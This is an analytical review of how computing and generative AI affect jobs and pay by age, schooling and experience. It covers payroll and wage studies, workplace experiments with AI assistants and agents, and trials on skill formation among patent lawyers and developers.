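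Goldin and Katz, in *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, accept that weaker institutions, globalisation and changing social norms each played some role in rising wage inequality. But they attribute most of the increase since 1980 to wider pay gaps between levels of education, above all to higher returns to education after high school. Autor estimates that these gaps account for about 60 percent of the growth in earnings inequality from 1980 to 2017, but only 40 percent from 2000 to 2017.

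These shares cannot settle the argument, because weaker unions and a lower minimum wage also widen the education gap by reducing the pay of people without degrees. According to Autor, workers with a high-school education or less supplied more than 75 percent of hours worked in 1963 and less than 40 percent in 2017. Growing scarcity should have raised their relative pay. Their relative pay fell instead, so employers must have wanted them less, or they must have lost bargaining power, or both.

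The minimum wage explains the bottom of the wage distribution in the 1980s well, but it does not explain why work changed most in the industries that bought the most computers, or why broadband helped skilled workers in Norway and hurt unskilled ones within a few years. Technology probably changed which workers employers wanted, and institutions affected how far other workers' pay fell.

### Losses among experienced and well-paid workers

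Workers can lose from a technology even when their occupation gains. Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller (2023) compared the text of patents with the tasks in each occupation to separate inventions that replace workers' tasks from inventions that complement them, then followed individual Americans in government earnings records. Exposure to inventions that replace tasks predicted slower earnings growth and more job losses for all types of workers. Exposure to inventions that complement tasks predicted higher employment and a larger total wage bill in the occupation, but lower earnings growth for many of its existing workers, chiefly those who were older or highly paid.

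Their explanation is that people's skills are partly specific to one generation of technology. Suppose a beginner at a drawing office earns $25 an hour and a veteran earns $40 because the veteran knows more about working on paper. Design software then arrives, and anyone who masters it earns $34. The beginner's pay rises by 36 percent and the veteran's falls by 15 percent. If the office employs equal numbers of each, average pay rises from $32.50 to $34, and anyone looking only at the average would conclude that draughtsmen had gained.

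Over a longer historical period, older workers also suffered larger employment losses than younger ones when new technology reached their occupations, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*. This fits poorly with the idea that directing a technology rewards skill in general. Much of the most expert workers' pay may depend on knowledge that a new tool makes obsolete, even though they would seem best placed to judge its output.

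Computer skills go out of date quickly. David Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020) used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast each occupation's requirements changed. They describe pay over a career as rising with learning on the job and falling as old skills lose value. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering at first earn much more than other graduates, but this premium shrinks fast. An earlier version of the study found that the premium for applied science and technology degrees fell by more than half in the first ten years of work. Many of these graduates move into occupations that change more slowly.

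The premium falls partly because other graduates catch up, some of whom, such as future doctors and lawyers, are still training in their twenties. It can also disappear because the skill becomes obsolete. For example, a programmer can lose the premium when employers switch to a new programming language, even if nobody else has learned the old one.

### Skills that spread to other occupations

Most of these studies examine whether technology raises or lowers the value of a given skill. Elmer Li, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, examines whether it changes which skills employers combine in one job. *Occupational Skill Mixing Under Breakthrough GPTs* (Li, 2026), in which "GPTs" means general-purpose technologies, uses nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to 2024. Almost half of the skills employers listed for an occupation in 2024 had not appeared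 in that occupation's advertisements in 2010, but nearly all of those had already appeared in another occupation's. Li calls this skill mixing.

The skills spread mostly downward. Many of the skills that newly appeared in advertisements for machine operators and for elementary jobs such as cleaning came from professional occupations. Computer skills were the most over-represented. An earlier paper, *Optimal Skill Mixing Under Technological Advancements* (Li, 2023), gives an example from surveys of workers. For maids and housekeeping cleaners, dealing with people was four times as important as analytical skill in 2005, but the two were equally important by 2018.

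To find out whether technology caused the mixing, Li looked for patents that were both new and broadly useful. A patent counted as a breakthrough if its text was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Li measured its breadth by the technological fields of the patents that cited it:

generality = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of citations from each field)

Generality is 1 − 1² = 0 if all citations come from one field, and 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8 if they come equally from five. Patents for robotic warehouses and drone navigation scored high, and those for surgical staplers scored low. These inventions are all much narrower than electricity or computing, so Li's "general-purpose technologies" are closer to widely useful inventions.

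Li then matched the patents to the technologies that each occupation uses, and compared occupations in the same local area before and after their first exposure. The number of skills borrowed from other occupations rose by about 4 percent in the first year and stayed higher. In low-skill occupations, hourly pay rose by 2.7 percent and employment by 8.5 percent over six years. The effects in high-skill occupations were smaller and less certain. If these estimates are right, the gains went mainly to people with little formal skill, whose jobs came to include some of the work of better-paid jobs.

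The averages for all occupations are lower, with combined effects over the six years of 1.6 percent for pay and 5.5 percent for employment. Pay was at most about 1 percent higher in any single year than it would otherwise have been, and the difference had disappeared by the seventh year. The employment estimate is less reliable than the pay estimate, because employment in the exposed occupations was already moving slightly differently the year before exposure.

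The pay gain faded, as a premium does when more people learn a skill, but the employment figures don't fit that explanation well. Employment jumped by about 7 percent in the first year, but by the fifth it was back to roughly where it would have been otherwise. If newcomers had pushed pay back down, the occupations should have ended up with more workers.

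## Generative AI's effect on jobs and pay by age, schooling and experience

Economists can study fifty years of office computing but only three and a half years of generative AI. Most studies compare jobs and pay before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the latest data run to June 2026. That is long enough to look for the first two steps in the claim, that a technology replaces existing tasks and that the people who did them lose jobs or pay. It may also be long enough to see the start of the third step, higher pay for people who direct the technology.

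### Fewer young hires in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025, updated August 2026). They use payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could do or speed up each task.

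Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (1 − 89/110). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment at all ages rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed group, so the payroll records show no widespread loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

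The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022 employees of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and among young workers the fall has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Firms have also hired less, cutting back most on young people in exposed occupations. Most of those harmed are therefore people who were not hired. When telephone exchanges were automated, by contrast, women already working as operators fared badly, while the next generation found other work.

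Payroll records cannot show what happened to individual graduates who weren't hired into exposed occupations. Some probably took jobs in less exposed occupations, but those didn't grow enough to make up the difference. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 percent overall, while employment in every older group grew.

The losses also depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched occupations to Anthropic's labels for automation and augmentation, and found that young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common. Augmentation made no clear difference for young workers, but among workers over 40 it went with employment growth about 1.5 to 2.5 points faster.

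Average base pay, after inflation, has hardly changed, and it followed similar paths at every age and level of exposure to AI. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations where exposure is highest. If firms were rewarding people for directing AI, they might well do it through bonuses.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

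Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these patterns. Several other changes affected the same occupations at about the same time.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and higher rates usually slow hiring. But they tend to affect occupations such as construction, where AI exposure is low. Employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 17.8 points after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. That control uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect of higher rates on office work.

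Firms had also hired heavily for exposed occupations during the pandemic, so a correction was likely. The position of young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, improved by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, a correction that was complete by November 2022. A return to normal would not explain the other 17, which came later. The result also holds when technology firms and computing occupations are excluded.

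Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in junior hiring. It may have made firms less willing to hire beginners, who are difficult to train at a distance, and many jobs that can be done from home are also exposed to AI. Using job advertisements and online professional profiles, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Lambert and Schindler measured seniority by job level and Brynjolfsson's team by age, which may explain part of the disagreement.

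Controlling for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant. In the larger set of firms they observe from 2021, it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer significant. Whether to control for education depends on why graduates are doing badly. If the pandemic disrupted their schooling and left them less prepared, the control correctly removes that effect. But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of the effect of AI. Exposed occupations where few people have degrees have also lost young workers, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

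The direction of the gap is better established than its size, because the gap is much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically different from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers gaining. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which accounts for some of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so its records may miss young people who moved to smaller firms.

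### Junior and senior staff in firms that use AI

Comparing occupations does not show whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead. They combined LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements for about 281,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, about 10,400 firms had done so. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms and had 16 percent of the employees.

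From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted generative AI and firms that did not. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than at the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effects of firm-wide changes, and again found a gap of about 9 percent.

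Firms that adopted generative AI hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have, while about one fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as 80 percent, but they divide by the average for all firms, which is about five junior hires. Adopters are much larger and hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25 percent.

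The advertisements also give some direct evidence on which tasks disappeared. Adopters removed the tasks that AI does best from their junior advertisements but kept them in senior ones. Compared with other firms, the frequency of the most exposed tasks in adopters' junior advertisements fell 15 to 17 percentage points more than that of the least exposed. The first link predicts this, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Juniors did not take over senior tasks.

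But junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when firms could hardly have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over, because it is cheaper not to hire someone than to lay them off later. If so, some of the losses came before AI took over any tasks, and they could reverse if firms overestimated what AI would do.

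Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that might affect the comparison. More than half are in information or professional services, and they employ more people in exposed jobs. To check whether adopters were more sensitive to interest rates, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021 and found that adopters had not cut junior staff more than other firms afterward. They also cite supporting research on Sweden by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers.

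In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but it declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage the use of chatbots as at those that did, even when the encouragement came with training and a company chatbot. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

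The two studies measure adoption differently, and hiring a specialist to build AI into a firm's work is a bigger commitment than telling staff they may use a chatbot. Expectations could also explain part of the difference between their findings. If many Danish firms cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do, whether or not they were using it yet, a comparison of users with non-users would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility. A cause unrelated to AI that reduced junior hiring in both groups would produce the same result.

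### Where experience pays

Evidence on pay bears more directly on the third link. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026), Scott Davis starts from the idea that AI can replace codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge. He measures an occupation's need for tacit knowledge by its experience premium, the percentage by which its experienced workers out-earn its entry-level workers. The premium is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, 40 percent in the median occupation, and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts.

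Across 205 occupations, AI exposure alone has no relationship with wage growth since late 2022. A relationship appears when the effect of exposure is allowed to vary with the experience premium.

| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in yearly wage growth when AI exposure is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40 percent (the median) | −0.05 points, not distinguishable from zero |
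| High (the 90th percentile) | +0.2 points |

The first two rows imply that exposure is associated with faster wage growth in occupations where experienced workers earn at least about 50 percent more than beginners. Davis concludes that AI replaces entry-level workers and complements experienced ones. The effects are small. After three years, an occupation in the last row would pay about 0.6 percent more than a similar occupation with less exposure.

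A fall in junior hiring could produce the same pattern without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an occupation has 20 beginners on $30 an hour and 80 experienced workers on $60, so average pay is $54. If the number of beginners falls 19 percent, the average rises to about $54.95, or 1.8 percent. In an occupation where experienced workers earn only $33, the same cut raises average pay by just 0.3 percent. Average pay therefore rises most where the experience premium is high, as in Davis's results, and the article does not mention an adjustment for this.

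The ADP records allow a partial check because they follow people who stay with one employer. Their base pay has grown slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, and not only for the young. But starting pay for older new hires has risen slightly faster in exposed occupations. If AI is making experience more valuable, the higher pay seems to go to people who change employers.

### What a year of schooling and a year of work earn

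*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses individual wage data to estimate the value of schooling and experience separately. In its model, AI might move the two in opposite directions. Suppose one worker gained ten units of codified knowledge from a long education and another gained eight from a shorter one, a 25 percent difference. If an AI system gives both another 20 units, they can draw on 30 and 28, so the difference shrinks to 7 percent and an extra year of schooling earns less.

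In the model, judgment learned through practice becomes more valuable because it works best together with codified knowledge, which everybody now has. People learn this judgment fastest early in their careers, so the early years of work gain the most value. But people also learn particular tools and routines at work, and AI makes some of that knowledge obsolete. Workers with long careers have more of this knowledge, so the later years of work can lose value.

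Levy Yeyati and colleagues studied how the effect of schooling on pay changed after ChatGPT's release. They used about 656,000 wage records from 2018 to June 2026, taken from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, such as waiters and truck drivers. In the most exposed occupations, a year of schooling added about 7.5 percent to pay before ChatGPT and 6.9 percent afterwards. In the least exposed occupations, it added 1.7 percent in both periods.

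An additional year of work now raises pay by more than it used to for people with less than about 18 years of experience, and by less for people with more experience than that. The table shows this change alongside the change in total pay for someone with 16 years of schooling, typical of a college graduate. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give the total only for a worker with 15 years of experience, and the other totals are approximations from their formula.

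| Years since leaving school | Change in what one more year of work adds to pay | Change in a graduate's pay, relative to the least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26% | about −5% |
| 15 | close to zero | −3.2% |
| 25 | −0.12% | about −3.5% |
| 35 | about −0.3% | about −5.5% |

The pay gap between a graduate with 15 years of experience and one with three has grown by nearly 2 percent, but only because the less experienced graduate lost more. No group of graduates in the table had the absolute gain from AI that the third link would require. The last column is the least secure part of the result because it depends on the pay of waiters and truck drivers, which may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of workers after the pandemic.

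The fall in the value of schooling appeared in the first year after ChatGPT's release, with no trend before it. A test that set the shock in January 2020 found no effect, so the pandemic is an unlikely cause. The fall remains when computing occupations are left out. But the estimate depends on how economists treat the highest earners, whose exact pay the Census Bureau hides. These workers make up 11.5 percent of records in the exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the others, and the Bureau changed its method in April 2023. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the figure given for each of these workers as a minimum, and estimate that the value of a year of schooling fell by 0.55 points. The fall is only 0.09 if they accept the Bureau's substitute figures, and 0.53 if they apply the old cap to every year. They also cite a 2026 working paper by Absawy that used the same survey and found a rising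 education premium.

The rise in the value of early experience is more consistent across these tests, but it depends on the measure of exposure and is much weaker with the ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. Part of the rise may also come from hiring. Firms that take on fewer beginners may choose better ones, whose pay would then be a poor measure of the value of experience itself. The late-career decline is the weakest finding, because the value of long experience may already have been changing before ChatGPT.

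Both wage studies find that the pay gap between beginners and mid-career workers widened in at least some exposed occupations, but they conflict over older workers. Davis sees less reason to worry about older, experienced workers where the experience premium is high, whereas Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that experience beyond about 18 years has lost value. Davis has only two wages per occupation, entry-level and experienced, so his method could not detect a pattern that rises with experience and then falls. A late-career loss would also fit the slower earnings growth that Kogan and colleagues found among older workers. But the late-career estimate is uncertain, so the question remains open.

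### Lower pay, or no change

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, find a much larger loss in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They measure exposure by what people use Claude for and compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no effect on employment. They estimate the cost at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the 6.7 percent seems to describe the level of pay rather than its yearly growth.

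Low earners lost most in Edlich and Slok's estimates, with declines of 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3 percent among service workers. Davis also found losses where experience earns little, but they were about a quarter of a point a year. A 24 percent effect within about two years is hard to believe, especially when the payroll records show almost no difference in base pay. The highly exposed group is also only around 4 percent of American employees, so bad years in a few occupations, for reasons other than AI, could account for much of the result. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. That is one of the outcomes that would weaken the claim, but their evidence is too weak to establish it.

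The Danish survey comes closest to testing the third link, because it records who uses AI and what they do with it. Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users where employers encouraged use, and about 4 percent more elsewhere. But they already had the same advantage before ChatGPT existed, as French computer users did before they got computers. When Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same people over time, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

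Some users had taken on work that amounts to directing the technology, such as checking chatbots' output, fitting chatbots into a team's work and writing rules for their use. About 17 percent of users whose employers promoted chatbots reported new tasks of some kind, compared with 8 percent of other users. People with new AI-related tasks, daily users and those who said they saved over an hour a day all earned no more than they otherwise would have.

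Wage agreements probably don't explain the result, because it was the same for software developers, who negotiate individually, and teachers, whose pay is set centrally. Users may overestimate how much time they save, or accept the same pay for easier or more interesting work. Two years may also be too short to see an effect. In Nelson and Phelps's model, people who adapt quickly take many years to build up their lead, and the Lowell weavers waited about half a century for higher pay.

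Danish chatbot users who had changed occupation since ChatGPT's release saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers. They tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. The most common moves were into IT support and office work, which people can enter without a licence or a particular degree. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may have given these people access to expertise they lacked. But the comparison group includes workers who stayed in the same occupation, and people who change occupation often do so for a raise. A comparison with non-users who also moved would show how much of the gain came from AI.

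## Who gains most from directing AI, in experiments and in records of use

Wages can take years to respond to a new technology, but an experiment can show within hours whose work the technology improves. In the best-known early experiments with generative AI, weaker and less experienced workers improved most.

*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, that suggested replies during chats with customers. Staff got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With it, less experienced staff resolved 30 percent more issues an hour. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work slipped a little. The suggestions drew on chats by the most productive staff, so the assistant passed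 their habits on to beginners. Beginners who had the assistant were also less likely to quit.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. GPT-4 improved the quality of work by 43 percent among consultants who had started below average and by 17 percent among those who had started above it, which narrowed the gap between them. But on a problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

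### Equal tasks and unequal jobs

Guy Lichtinger, who studied junior hiring with Hosseini, accepts these findings but doubts that we can learn much about inequality from them. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, he points out that everyone in these experiments does the same task, whereas juniors and seniors in a real firm mostly do different ones.

Suppose a junior lawyer can write two memos a day and a senior lawyer four. With AI, the junior writes four and the senior five, so in an experiment where both write memos, the senior's lead falls from 100 percent to 25 percent. In their firm, only the junior writes memos, and the senior uses them to advise clients. If AI cuts the price of a memo from $200 to $80, the value of the junior's output falls from $400 to $320 a day. The senior gets the memos sooner and can advise three clients a day instead of two, which at $600 a client raises the value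 of the senior's output from $1,200 to $1,800. That is 5.6 times the junior's, up from three times, although AI helped the junior more in the experiment.

These experiments also give workers a tool and measure what they produce with it, so they cannot show when a firm decides not to fill a job. Reduced hiring accounts for most of the employment loss among young workers since 2022. Lichtinger adds that AI might narrow pay gaps by letting more people into well-paid occupations, an effect the experiments miss, and concludes that AI's overall effect on inequality is unknown.

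### Experts and novices with AI agents

Someone using a chat assistant still does much of the task. An AI agent carries out a multi-step assignment using tools and with little supervision, so its user mainly decides what to ask for and judges the result. ZR Research's *Who the Agent Rewards* contrasts the early experiments with newer evidence that people with more expertise gain more from agents.

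Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

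Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence of it, such as a passed test. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else's.

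Claude took about 12 actions for each prompt from an expert and about five for each prompt from a novice. Much of this difference seems to come from the kinds of work experts do. When Anthropic compared similar work by people in similar occupations, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions. At that rate, Claude takes about 41 percent more actions per prompt for people at the top of the scale than for people at the bottom, rather than 140 percent more.

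The early experiments measured how much a tool improved each person's work. Anthropic measured only how well people did with the tool, so its records don't show whether agents help experts more than novices. Suppose a novice could have finished 1 percent of these tasks alone and an expert 20 percent. If they finish 15 and 33 percent with Claude, the novice has gained 14 percentage points and the expert 13. Agents could therefore help novices more, even though experts do better with them.

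The expertise ratings might also depend on how well the session went. One sign Claude used to judge expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user might seem less expert because the session went badly.

Anthropic's findings also suggest that many people could learn to direct an agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. Most of the improvement from knowing the subject better came between novice and intermediate level, so a working knowledge was nearly as useful as mastery. If that holds for other work, the number of people who can direct AI well could grow quickly, and any pay premium for directing it might not last long.

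In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, handed the task over and checked only the surface. However, people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to finish less of the task. With so few participants, the study is better at describing these habits than at measuring how common they are.

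### Who assigns work to agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, examined records from Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once. About 27 percent of users used "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of job. The heaviest users at OpenAI assigned, monitored, reviewed and coordinated several streams of work at once.

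That is close to what directing a technology means, but it is still unusual. Among people active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1 percent of those with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17 percent of those with business accounts. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and know the models unusually well, so their use is a poor guide to other workplaces.

The records measure activity, which can grow much faster than the value of the work. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, in June 2026 as in November 2025. That doesn't mean these employees did 13 times as much useful legal work. The study also has no data on pay. In Denmark, people who had taken on new AI-related tasks earned no more than they otherwise would have.

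In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) used skill files to see which occupations' tasks people were building agents to do. They collected about 888,000 files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the files' descriptions with nearly 18,000 tasks in the O*NET database. An occupation scores high if its tasks closely resemble the work the files describe.

Scores rise with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall as pay rises among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the work of highly paid professionals may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals can choose how quickly to write it down. They may have good reason to wait, because a surgeon or lawyer who writes years of tacit knowledge into a file of instructions makes it easier for others to do the same work.

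The scores don't show that people in an occupation are using the files. The contributors are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and a programmer can publish a file for drafting contracts that no lawyer ever runs. The link with pay comes from comparing occupations at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether building agents raises anyone's wage.

Early-career employees may be using AI more than executives. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports OpenAI figures showing that six months after adopting AI, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did. Message counts are a crude measure of use, since assistants may send messages for executives.

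### Checking the result

Directing an agent includes judging its output, and people differ in how well they can do that. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. Checking takes effort and catches only some errors. When the worker catches one, they redo the task by hand. The chance that a task they hand over ends up right is therefore:

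pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ × p_w

Here pₐ is the chance that the AI gets it right, φ is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches, and p_w is the chance that the worker gets it right by hand.

The example below uses the payoffs and success rates from the paper's illustration, with simplified choices for checking. The AI is right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. The worker gains 8 points from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and loses 3 to effort when doing the task by hand. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and also loses 30 percent of the points the worker loses to effort. Checking takes 0.5 points of effort. A good checker catches 80 percent of the AI's errors and a poor one catches 13 percent.

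| How the task gets done | Chance it is right | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| By AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| By AI, with a poor checker | 68% | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| By AI, with a good checker | 86% | 4.7 | 10.0 |

Before AI, both workers did the task by hand and were equally valuable to their employer. With AI, the good checker hands the task over and checks the result, which raises the value to the employer from 6.6 to 10.0. The poor checker is better off not checking, and the value to the employer falls to 4.9. Skipping the check is sensible for this worker, because checking would catch too few errors to be worth the effort. But the worker saves all the effort and loses less from a failure than the employer does.

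A better AI can make the result worse for the employer. If the AI were right only half the time, the poor checker would keep doing the task by hand, and the employer would still get 6.6. When the AI is right 65 percent of the time, that worker hands the task over to it, and the employer gets 4.9. In this example, the employer gains from unchecked AI only once it is right about 72 percent of the time. Above about 92 percent, even the good checker would stop checking because so few errors remain, and the two workers would again be equally valuable.

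In the model, delegating a given kind of task is worthwhile either every time or never. Someone who becomes slightly better at checking may therefore switch from doing all such tasks by hand to delegating all of them.

Huang and colleagues calculate what a worker is worth to an employer, which may differ from what the employer pays. Good checkers would earn more only if employers could recognise them. When a task has a clear result, an employer could tell a success rate of 86 percent from one of 65 percent after a few dozen attempts, but in law or medicine an error may stay hidden for years.

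### What patent lawyers kept without the tool

Patent drafting is that kind of work. A patent's claims define what it protects, and a careless word in them can weaken the patent in court long after the lawyer has finished drafting. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether three months of AI assistance changed how well patent lawyers worked with and without the tool.

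Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper, reports that the researchers recruited 133 lawyers at 11 American firms that regularly do patent work for Google. They randomly assigned 90 to use an unreleased Google writing tool, which could rewrite passages, give feedback and look for inconsistencies, and 43 to work without generative AI. About 10 days and 90 days after starting, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an invention they had not seen before. At 90 days, both groups also corrected a draft full of errors without AI. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

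The results below are in standard deviations of the control group's scores. A lead of 0.34 would move a typical lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100.

| Task | AI allowed for the treated group? | Lead of the treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Yes | 0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | Yes | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft, day 90 | No | 0.32 |

Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained most while they had the tool, as weaker workers had in the earlier experiments. When they worked without it, senior lawyers who had used AI outscored other seniors by 0.45 standard deviations, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors had more strong scores and more weak ones. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of the "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist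 behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people, seven of them in the control group. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for their average is about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could have missed a substantial gain or loss. The margin for the seniors is about 0.5, which is also large compared with a lead of 0.45. The researchers' statistical methods may be more precise, but the difference between juniors and seniors remains much less certain than the gain from using the tool. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's registration, allowed for up to 350 participants.

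The 42 lawyers who missed the final task are a smaller concern, because about a third of each group dropped out. A bigger one is that correcting a draft resembles what senior lawyers do every day. Three months of reviewing AI's suggestions may have given the seniors extra practice at a familiar skill, while the juniors were still learning what a good draft looks like. Google also paid for the study and supplied the tool. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that three months is too short to show the effect on a career.

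### Where future directors would learn

Other trials suggest that what beginners learn depends on how they use AI. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a test of how well they understood the code, unless they had used AI for explanations instead of having it do the work. But the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

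Four professors ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who first used AI to pull legal materials together were later better at applying the rules without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. They may have learned more about law, or they may just have started the later task with a better summary.

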